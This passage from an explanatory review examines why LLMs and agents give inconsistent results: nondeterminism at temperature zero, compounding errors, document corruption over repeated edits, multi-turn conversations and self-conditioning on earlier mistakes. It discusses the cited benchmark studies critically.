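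The airline results give the objection some support. GPT-5.5 solves more tasks than GPT-5.2 and solves more of them every time, so a customer would find it more dependable whether or not OpenAI worked on consistency separately. The best evidence for the researchers' reply comes from the discrimination results. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeed in about 80% of runs, but only GPT-5.5's confidence gives much indication of which runs have failed. An airline with staff to check some of the agent's work would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.5. This comparison rests on 16 failed runs for one model and 14 for the other, so a larger test could change the result.

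A second objection is that reliability in this sense is not always desirable. Someone who uses an agent for brainstorming wants different ideas each time. The researchers agree, and suggest that users leave out or reweight the dimensions that don't suit their purpose. In customer service, the case for consistent outcomes is strong, but it is less clear that an agent should always take the same steps.

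### Models released since the study

The study covers no model released after May 19, 2026, and the researchers had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when they published the final results. The study's scores may not carry over to newer models. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that any change to the model, the prompt or the tools can invalidate earlier evidence, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects. They also want developers to state what counts as a failure. They consider an agent reliable when it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person, but in τ-bench the same agent would fail any task that required a change to the database.

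Later measurements come from OpenRouter, a company that routes users' requests to many model providers and regularly runs the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On November 20, 2026, the highest success rate was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1, a model older than GPT-5.2. This is poor evidence of the newest models' progress, because OpenRouter chose the benchmark to compare providers, not models. An average of 80% is also compatible with a pass^8 between 17% and 80%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks.

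## How small random differences turn into different outcomes

When two runs of the same task end differently, the cause is often small, such as a choice between two likely words or a rounding error. Most of these differences do not affect the user. But in a conversation the model works from its own earlier replies, so a small difference can grow.

### The same output, the same quality and the right answer

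Someone who asks for a consistent model may want identical text, equally good work, or correct work every time. Identical text can still be wrong. If a model misreads the house-resale problem and runs on a server that always gives the same reply to the same message, it will report a profit of $195,000 every time. Another model might explain the correct answer, $70,000, in different words each time, which few users would mind.

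Identical output can still lead to different outcomes when a task depends on something outside the conversation. A booking request that succeeds on Monday will fail on Tuesday if the flight has sold out in the meantime. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, lists live databases, web pages and tool timeouts among the sources of variation that no model setting can remove.

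### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperatures above 0, the software draws each token with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same seed gives the same draws if the model, the text and the numerical calculations are also the same. A developer can instead avoid the draws by setting the temperature to 0. Neither method guarantees identical replies, because the model's scores for the tokens can change slightly.

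Computers store numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models. This format has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each result rounds down to 1.

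Small random differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different computer setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0 the software therefore picked different words, and the two replies diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and in how many requests the software handled at once. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, though an average over many problems can hide many changes in individual answers. When the researchers used 32-bit numbers for the calculations, the variation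 almost disappeared.

Researchers disagree about why the order of additions can change on the same hardware. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel computation, because a GPU carries out many calculations at once and they may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quotes this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and argues that it is mostly wrong. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical down to the last bit. They say that when a model computes a reply, the order of additions does not normally depend on which calculation finishes first.

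They attribute the differences to batching instead. A server handles requests from several users together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. To keep the whole GPU occupied, the software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. The rounding in one user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though no text passes between users. Yuan and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, since batch size was one of the factors they varied.

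### The price of identical replies

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. Then 992 replies said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", both of which are true. The replies kept diverging, and after 1,000 tokens the most common version had appeared only 78 times.

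The company's remedy keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software runs more slowly. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software, though the researchers had not put much effort into optimizing it.

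*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-42. The server generates tokens as usual, verifies them and rolls back if the check fails. It can limit this check to requests that need identical output, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic.

Identical replies help a developer reproduce a fault and find its cause, but they probably have little effect on the success rate. A model might solve a task in six runs out of ten at temperature 0. If it always did its additions in the same order, it would give the same reply every time, right or wrong. U would fall to zero, but over many such tasks the model would probably still get about 60% right. A user who rewords the request may also get a different result.

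### From one word to a different conversation

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's work as a loop:

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_{r+1}

The state S_r is everything available to the agent in round r, including the history, its tools and the state of the outside world. The model writes a text, Y_r, from which the surrounding program extracts an action, A_r. The action produces a result, O_r. The next state depends on all three, so a difference in Y_r can affect every later round. In the paper's customer-service example, the same message might lead the agent to ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the customer's account in another and recommend escalation to a human in a third.

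The same thing can happen without tools. Suppose the user in the house-resale conversation has given the price and the rise in value. The model's two most likely first words are "Josh", which leads to "Josh made a profit of $120,000", and "Did", which leads to "Did Josh have any other costs?" If the model asks the question, the user mentions the repairs, and the model can calculate the profit with no wrong figure in its history. If it states the profit instead, the $120,000 stays in the history and may mislead the model later.

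The user's next message may change as well. Laban and colleagues' simulated user receives the whole conversation before it chooses what to reveal, so a different reply can lead it to reveal a different detail or use different wording. But many differences have no lasting effect, as in the example of Feynman's birthplace. Two diverging conversations may also come back to the same answer if the user restates the whole request.

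### Lowering the temperature

Laban and colleagues tested whether a lower temperature would make conversations more reliable. They chose 40 pass-or-fail tasks in programming, database queries, tool calls and math, and ran each one 20 times per condition with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models received each task either in one complete message (FULL) or piece by piece over several turns (SHARDED). In the SHARDED conversations, the researchers varied the simulated user's temperature as well as the model's. These are some of the values of U, the unreliability:

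| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FULL, model at 1 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| FULL, model at 0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| SHARDED, model and user at 1 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| SHARDED, model at 0, user at 1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| SHARDED, model at 1, user at 0 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| SHARDED, model and user at 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 on both sides reduced U by 19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for GPT-4o, so the researchers' conclusion that this is ineffective in multi-turn conversations seems too strong. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since a single task can move the average by 2.5 points.

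The gap that remains at temperature 0 is harder to attribute to chance. If the percentiles use linear interpolation, a U of 30 means roughly a dozen of the 40 tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, compared with about one task for GPT-4o with complete instructions.

Laban and colleagues attribute the gap to cascading deviations, in which one different token in an early turn changes the turns that follow. This is plausible, but they compared only the final scores, so the experiment does not show where the runs diverged. The models also do worse on these tasks when the information arrives in pieces. If a model is close to the border between success and failure, the same amount of random variation will change the outcome more often.

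Rabanser and colleagues found that their agents' behavior still varied at temperature 0, and they attribute this to causes other than sampling. On τ-bench, this attribution is correct only if the simulated customer added no random variation.

### Must errors compound?

Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and a failed step cannot be repaired, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

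Independence is a stronger condition than it may appear. Without it, the chance that every step succeeds is

p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

where p_i is the probability that step i succeeds if all the earlier steps did. This product equals p^n if every p_i is the same, but there are good reasons for them to differ. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it will complete 100-step tasks about 57% of the time. Raising an average to a power gives too low a figure here, as it did with pass^k.

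A success rate from short tests can also be too high for longer tasks if later steps become harder as the history grows. Models may do worse after their own errors. This matters when an agent has to recover from a mistake, but it doesn't affect the chance of completing a run with no errors.

Whether an agent can recover depends on the task. It may be impossible to reverse a transfer to the wrong bank account. On the other hand, Hydari and Iqbal describe a data-analysis agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and revises the code. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its failed steps, the success rate per step rises from p to

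p + (1 − p) × r

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and corrects an error with probability r = 0.9, its effective success rate per step is 0.999, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. But the agent has to notice an error before it can correct it, and a wrong figure in a document produces no error message.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how such damage builds up. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Every editing instruction comes with another that reverses it. For example, a model splits a nonprofit's accounts into a separate file for each expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original,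 so a program can score the result by comparing the two versions. A model that ignored both instructions would also get a perfect score, so the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits.

They tested 19 models on sequences of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit was a separate session in which the model received the current documents and one complete instruction, without the history or the original, so errors accumulated in the documents rather than in the conversation. Because a model had little chance of restoring lost information, this design nearly met the condition that nothing can repair a failed step.

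After 20 edits, the average loss across all the models was about 50%, and the three best models lost about 25% on average. Most of the damage came from what the researchers call critical failures, round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points. The table compares the results with what p^10 would predict from the first round trip:

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Score after 10 | Predicted score | No critical failure after 1 | No critical failure after 10 | Predicted |
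|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 | 93.5% | 61.9% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 | 86.3% | 50.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 | 86.1% | 44.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 | 85.1% | 28.5% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 | 81.5% | 38.7% | 13% |

The prediction is too pessimistic in every case. The last three columns are the better test of independence, because a critical failure still counts even if the model later repairs the damage. GPT-5.4 had a 14% chance of a critical failure in the first round trip. The chance fell to about 5% per round trip towards the end among sequences that had not yet had one, probably because some documents and edits are easier than others, so the sequences that survive are mostly the easy ones. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated some that the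 model had already managed.

The researchers extended some sequences to 100 edits. GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7, while p^50 would give 5. Damage accumulated more slowly, but none of the models they tested at this length levelled off.

A short test can also be a poor guide to which model will last longer. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. GPT-5.4 also did much worse on longer documents, scoring 91 after 20 edits on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on those of 10,000. In the researchers' basic setup, its score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 when it was given tools to read and write files and run code.

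Newer models may well do better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Results also depend on the type of document. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python programs almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

In an office, someone could repair much of the damage by keeping the original document and restoring it after a bad edit. They would still have to notice the damage, which is fairly easy if an edit should change one line but much harder if it reorganizes the whole document.

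## Tasks the user explains piece by piece

In the document-editing test, every instruction was complete, and the errors built up in the documents. In a chat, the user may need several messages to give a complete instruction. In the study that includes the house-resale problem, Laban and colleagues found that models scored 39% lower on average when they received a task piece by piece instead of in one message. The first version of the study came out in May 2025. The final version won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

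### Splitting an instruction

Each piece of an instruction is a *shard*. A language model marks the units of information in the original instruction, and the researchers drop any instruction with fewer than three units. The model then rewrites each unit as something a user might type. The first shard has to state the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order.

In one of the math problems, Jay needs 60 snowballs and can build 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The first shard is the question, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later shards give the target, the building rate and the melting rate. The answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before the user gives the melting rate will probably answer three hours.

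The researchers then check that the shards still contain everything in the original instruction. A model attempts the task ten times with the original instruction, ten times with a list of all the shards and ten times with a shuffled list. The researchers keep the task only if the average score with each list is at least 80% of the score with the original. Finally, two of them read every set of shards and edit or reject it if necessary. The process took about three hours of manual work per 100 instructions and produced 627 instructions for six kinds of task.

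### The simulated conversation

The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, opens with the first shard and, after each reply, chooses which shard to reveal next. For example, if the model asks how fast Jay works, the user can respond with the building rate.

Another program based on GPT-4o-mini sorts each reply into one of seven types: an answer, a single question, several questions, a discussion of the problem, several conditional answers, a refusal or an empty reply. If there is an answer, the software extracts and grades it. The conversation ends when an answer is fully correct or no shards remain, so the model has seen the whole instruction by the end of every failed conversation.

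A run's score is the score of the best answer in the conversation. This gives models an advantage over the single-message version, where they can answer only once, but they are not told that the request will arrive in pieces.

In the caption and summary tasks, each message adds material and the model has to write an updated version every time, so the researchers did not need a language model to play the user. For the other four tasks, they read a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

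The experiment covered 15 models, with ten runs per instruction in each of three conditions, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The conditions were FULL, SHARDED and a control, CONCAT, which puts all the shards into one message as a list. Because CONCAT presents the reworded text in a single turn, it separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of the rewording.

### How much the models lost

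The table averages the published scores over the 15 models, except for summaries, where two models could not handle the length of the documents.

| Task | What the model writes | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database | a database query | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Actions | a set of tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Math | the answer to a word problem | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
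| Data-to-text | a caption for a table | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summary | a summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Every model did worse on every task in conversation, except that one gained 0.2 points on captions. In CONCAT, models kept 95.1% of their FULL score on average, so lost information and changed wording can explain only a small part of the drop. These factors matter more for weak models, since three of the weakest kept only 86% to 92%.

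The 80% rule makes a high CONCAT score more likely, because it removes tasks on which models do badly when given the list of shards. But the comparison between CONCAT and SHARDED is still fair, since both use the same shards. For database queries, the average score was 81 with the list and 36 in conversation.

The 39% is a relative loss. Dividing the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each model and task gives an average of 61%, so models lost on average 39% of what they had scored with complete instructions. In the paper's introduction, Laban and colleagues also describe a fall from 90 points to 65. This absolute loss of 25 points roughly agrees with the table, where the average over the six tasks falls by 26 points.

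The starting score of 90 does not match the table, however, where the average is 66 with complete instructions and 39 in conversation. A loss of 26 points from 66 is about 39%, while a loss of 25 points from 90 would be only 28%. Even the four pass-or-fail tasks average 84 with complete instructions and 49 in conversation. A starting score of 90 is typical of the stronger models on those tasks, but not of the experiment as a whole. The 39% loss is the better figure to quote because it follows from the published scores.

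Aptitude, the score in a very good run, fell 15% on average, from 76 to 65. Unreliability, the gap between a very good run and a very bad one, rose 112%, from 24 to 50. With complete instructions, the strongest models were also the most reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unreliability of 13, compared with 49 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In conversation, their unreliability rose to 50 and 56, so most of Gemini's advantage disappeared. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thinking before they reply, lost about as much as the others.

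The small drop in aptitude shows that many of the failures occurred on tasks that the same model could still solve in some conversations. But the loss of ability may not be small, since aptitude leaves out most failures on pass-or-fail tasks.

### Two messages are enough to cause a loss

Few people reveal one detail per message, so the researchers tested whether larger pieces would help. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into sets of two to seven. These are some of the values of U, the unreliability:

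| Number of messages | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 32 |
| 2 | 49 | 45 |
| 4 | 65 | 58 |
| 8 | 71 | 56 |

Laban and colleagues conclude that once a task is split across two or more messages, the size of the pieces makes little difference. That seems right for GPT-4o-mini beyond the first few messages, but GPT-4o was considerably less reliable with eight messages than with two. A user who can't give all the details at once would probably do better to send two long messages than eight short ones.

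The loss with two messages may also be smaller for simpler tasks. These instructions had eight parts, so the first of two messages could leave out several details that the model might then guess wrong.

### Four possible causes

The researchers looked for causes of failure by comparing successful and unsuccessful conversations. This can show what tends to accompany failure, but identifying what causes it is harder.

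The researchers suspect, first, that models answer too early. A model that lacks a detail may invent one, as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did with the pastries, and the invented detail then stays in the conversation history. For code and math, the researchers grouped conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, models usually answered in the first turn, so the timing varied too little for a comparison.

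Some of this difference probably arises because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress against the conversation's actual length, a correct first answer would always fall in the last fifth, and any first answer in the opening fifth must have been wrong. The comparison would then make early answers look more harmful than they are.

An experiment that changed the model's behavior gives better evidence. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details before it answers. Its accuracy on sharded math problems rose from 44.7% to 55.6%. The untrained model scored 71.5% with all the shards in one message, so the training closed about 40% of the gap. Laban and colleagues found that a hint alone helped much less. They told GPT-4o that users might leave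 things out and that it could ask for clarification, and its average on the four pass-or-fail tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

Models also seem to build on their earlier answers instead of starting again. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Tasks with many shards allow more attempts and may need longer answers anyway, so part of this growth could come from the choice of tasks.

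The lengths of correct answers are more convincing evidence. Correct programs from conversations averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for correct programs from complete instructions. The tasks that models solve in conversation are probably the easier ones, so their programs should be shorter. The extra length suggests that code written for an early guess stays in the program after the user gives the real requirement. But these programs were all correct, so their length doesn't show how often leftover code causes failures.

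Models may also neglect the middle of the conversation. Summaries can test this because the model has to cite its documents, and each message brings two new ones. After eight messages, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest message, 13% to those from the first, and only 8% each to those from the second and third. An equal split would give each message about 12%. This is fairly direct evidence of neglect in summaries, but it may not apply to a math problem, where the whole conversation is short and each shard is a single sentence.

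The last explanation is that models write too much. For each model and instruction, Laban and colleagues ranked the ten runs by average reply length, which keeps the difficulty of the task constant. The two runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the two with the longest scored 35.6. The difference was larger for database queries (43.8 and 31.3), but for tool calls the runs with the shortest replies did worst.

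The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. But success may also cause shorter replies, because answers tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, so a run that ends early with a correct answer will have a lower average length. The pattern fits both explanations except in the tool-call task.

### Results for newer models

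In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, compared with 39% for earlier models. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published a test of five models on the same 627 instructions. The gap between FULL and SHARDED, on a scale of 0 to 100, was:

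| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped the least when the instructions came piece by piece. Most models' scores dropped a lot on tool calls and database queries but little on summaries. The results for code and math varied more from model to model.

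These gaps are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and scored only the final reply, whereas Laban and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and counted the best answer in the conversation. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, lost 28 points in Laban and colleagues' test and 19 in Li and colleagues' test. Scoring only the final reply should, if anything, have increased the loss, so another difference in the set-up must have reduced it.

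Comparing models within the new test is safer. There, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.6 points less than GPT-4o, a real but modest improvement for two models so far apart in age. The main results also come from one conversation per model and instruction, so they measure the average loss but not how much the outcome varies between runs.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the method to questions that require several facts, such as one about a series "created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". They tested ten models on 750 questions, with five runs each, and measured how many words each answer shared with the correct one. When the models answered from memory, their average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0, a loss of 17%. When software searched a collection of documents for them at every turn, using all the user's messages so far, the loss was 11.7%.

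Much of this loss came from the rewording. Without document search, models scored 20.5 in CONCAT, so they lost 2.5 points to the rewording and 1.5 to the conversation. With search, the average score over seven search methods was slightly higher in SHARDED than in CONCAT. Some methods found fewer relevant documents when the question was written as a list of clues, and they had several more chances to search in a conversation.

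The models' unreliability still rose by 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model in the test, lost 5.4 points on average. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost an average of only 0.7, but its unreliability nearly doubled, so its scores varied a good deal.

### Does the model lack information or fail to use it?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that models do worse when users explain a task piece by piece, but disagree about why. They think models can do the tasks but misunderstand what users want because users leave out too much. They argue that neither larger models nor better training can solve this on its own.

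They begin by separating the model's understanding of the request from its ability to fulfil it:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

C is the conversation so far, R is a reply and I is something the user might want. P(I | C) is the probability that the model takes I to be the user's intent, and P(R | I) is the probability that it gives reply R to someone who wants I. The sum runs over all possible intents.

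This formula assumes that once the model has understood the request, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its reply. Without that assumption, the first factor would be P(R | I, C). In the house-resale conversation, a model might understand that the user wants Josh's profit after all costs and still reuse the wrong figure of $120,000 from its earlier reply. The formula assumes such mistakes don't happen, so it can't show that misunderstanding is the cause.

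In the original experiment, the models kept between 51% and 66% of their scores, with an average of 61%, so the relative loss is about 39%. Liu and colleagues report a loss of about 60% for models of all sizes, which they say suggests that greater ability does not help, but that figure is roughly the share the models kept. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give the loss as approximately 30%.

The averages are fairly similar across models, even with the right figure. Liu and colleagues explain this by a shared idea of the average user. When a detail is missing, all models supposedly fill it in with what most people would want, because they learned from similar data. If that were the main cause, one would expect different models to have trouble with the same tasks. These are the shares of the FULL score that four of them kept:

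| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Command A | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 84% | 62% | 70% | 61% |
| Database | 37% | 37% | 45% | 38% |
| Actions | 35% | 73% | 37% | 67% |
| Math | 82% | 70% | 71% | 77% |
| Data-to-text | 77% | 101% | 84% | 54% |
| Summary | 81% | 20% | 80% | 86% |
| Average | 66% | 60% | 64% | 64% |

The models had similar averages but very different strengths and weaknesses. Database queries were hard for all four, but Command A kept more than twice as much of its score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tool calls and only a quarter as much on summaries.

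The loss also varied in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which used the four pass-or-fail tasks and put the shards in a logical order. GPT-4o-mini lost 38% of its score and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost 36%, but GPT-5.2 lost nearly half, falling from 92.7 to 48.5. On code alone, DeepSeek lost 20% and GPT-5.2 lost 53%. The later results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B also vary too much to support a constant loss.

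GPT-5.2's result supports a weaker version of the claim, that a more capable model will not necessarily handle conversations better. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o-mini with complete instructions but worse in conversation. Some models and some kinds of training may still help.

Liu and colleagues' central claim is that the conversation lacks necessary information. They express this with H(I | C), which measures how uncertain the user's intent remains given the conversation. They say this uncertainty stays high because users compress a complicated wish into a few vague words. Even a larger model cannot recover details that the user never gave.

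That is true of the early turns. Before the user mentions the melting, no model can know that Jay needs five hours. But by the end of a failed conversation, the user has revealed every shard, and models usually succeed when they receive those same shards as a list. The conversation contains the user's messages as well as the model's replies, and additional text cannot make the intent more uncertain on average:

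H(I | messages, replies) ≤ H(I | messages)

If the user's messages are enough to identify the request, the whole conversation must be enough too. A model that misreads the conversation has failed to use the information in it. Liu and colleagues come close to accepting this later in their paper, when they write that the model usually has the facts but can't tell how the user wants to apply them. Their remedy, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one clear request, would hardly work if the conversation lacked the necessary information.

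Handa and Azad's experiment supports the same conclusion. In cases where the software had retrieved all the relevant documents for the models in both the single-message version and the conversation, the models still scored 11.6 points lower in conversation.

Results from Chen and colleagues also contradict the claim that better training can't help. After teaching five small models to wait, they trained them to answer at the end of a conversation as they would if they had received all the shards in one message. The models learned from their own single-message answers, not from those of a stronger model. On sharded math problems, they reached 92% to 100% of their original CONCAT scores. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Phi-4, the largest of the five, rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with its original CONCAT score of 89.4%. However, the training lowered the smallest model's CONCAT score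 by 7.6 points. The models were small and the problems elementary, but the results show that missing information does not make the gap unavoidable.

### Why an early guess can be reasonable

Liu and colleagues make a stronger case for early guesses. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and users often prefer a provisional answer to a series of questions. Someone who asks for a function to sort customer records may be happy with alphabetical order and never need to explain further, in which case a question would have slowed them down. The best policy depends on how often the guess is right and how easily the user can correct a wrong one.

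The simulated user makes correction harder because it rarely says that an answer is wrong and just reveals the next shard. Suppose the model reports a profit of $120,000 and the user replies, "He spent $50k on repairs". The user may be correcting the answer or adding a detail that the model should already have included. A model could reasonably take the lack of an objection as a sign that its answer was on the right track. Many real users would object, so recovering from a bad guess may be harder in the experiment than in an ordinary chat.

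But this ambiguity can't explain everything. In the captioning task, every message included an instruction to update the caption using all the information so far, and the average score still fell by about a third. Laban and colleagues also tried ending conversations by telling the model that its earlier answers were incorrect and listing every shard again. GPT-4o's average on the four pass-or-fail tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, so a clear correction helps. Yet GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the shards in one message with no earlier conversation. Nothing in the user's earlier messages conflicted with the list, so the model's own replies are the most likely source of the remaining 14-point gap.

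## The model's own earlier replies as a source of error

To test whether a model's own replies cause losses such as GPT-4o's 14-point gap, researchers keep the user's messages fixed, change only the earlier replies and see whether the outcome changes. The claim is that

E[S | U, do(A = a)] ≠ E[S | U, do(A = b)]

for some two sets of replies, a and b. U stands for the user's messages, A for the model's earlier replies, S for the final score and E for the average over repeated runs. The "do" means that the researchers put the replies into the history themselves instead of waiting to see which ones the model writes.

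The claim allows for both helpful and harmful replies, but it does not account for how a real user might have responded differently to a bad one.

### Why early and late errors go together

Runs that contain early mistakes often contain later ones too, but this alone does not show that the early mistakes cause the later ones, because a hard task can cause both. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of error at each turn on half its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. Even if earlier errors have no effect, it will make a mistake 36% of the time after an error and only 19% of the time after a correct reply.

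Failure on long tasks is ambiguous for a similar reason. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that it may just be small error rates compounding, and recommends comparing the model's performance with the original history to its performance with a reset or repaired one.

The evidence that earlier replies can help has the same weakness. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. The paper concludes that recovering from the first error helps with later ones. But the difference could also arise because an error that is easy to correct once is probably easy to correct again.

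A correlation can also be much stronger than the effect of an intervention. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise a text to an exact word count while a program reported precisely what was still wrong. Some models kept producing the same draft. Among runs still failing after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower at the highest level of repetition than with no repetition, after adjusting for the size of the remaining error.

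The researchers then took runs in which the model had repeated a draft and deleted all but the current draft and feedback. Llama 3.1 8B then stopped repeating itself at the next step 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5 points. Repetition seems to be mostly a symptom of a run that is going badly, although the earlier drafts and feedback also contribute to it.

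### Errors planted in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task so simple that difficulty could hardly explain the errors. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the first experiment had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

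The error rate rose over the turns, so the failures were not just the result of a constant error rate over many turns. The researchers scored each update against the model's previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length had some effect. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with error-free histories. But all these models became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a history full of mistakes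 with another mistake.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering resisted the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Keeping only the last few turns also helped models that answered directly, but this works because the latest total includes everything before it. Asking models to check the previous total first helped Gemma 3 models at the start, but the extra text used up their context windows sooner.

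Later work shows that reasoning is not a general cure. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with wrong solutions and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. They used only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. These are average scores over four sets of competition math problems:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
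|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 |

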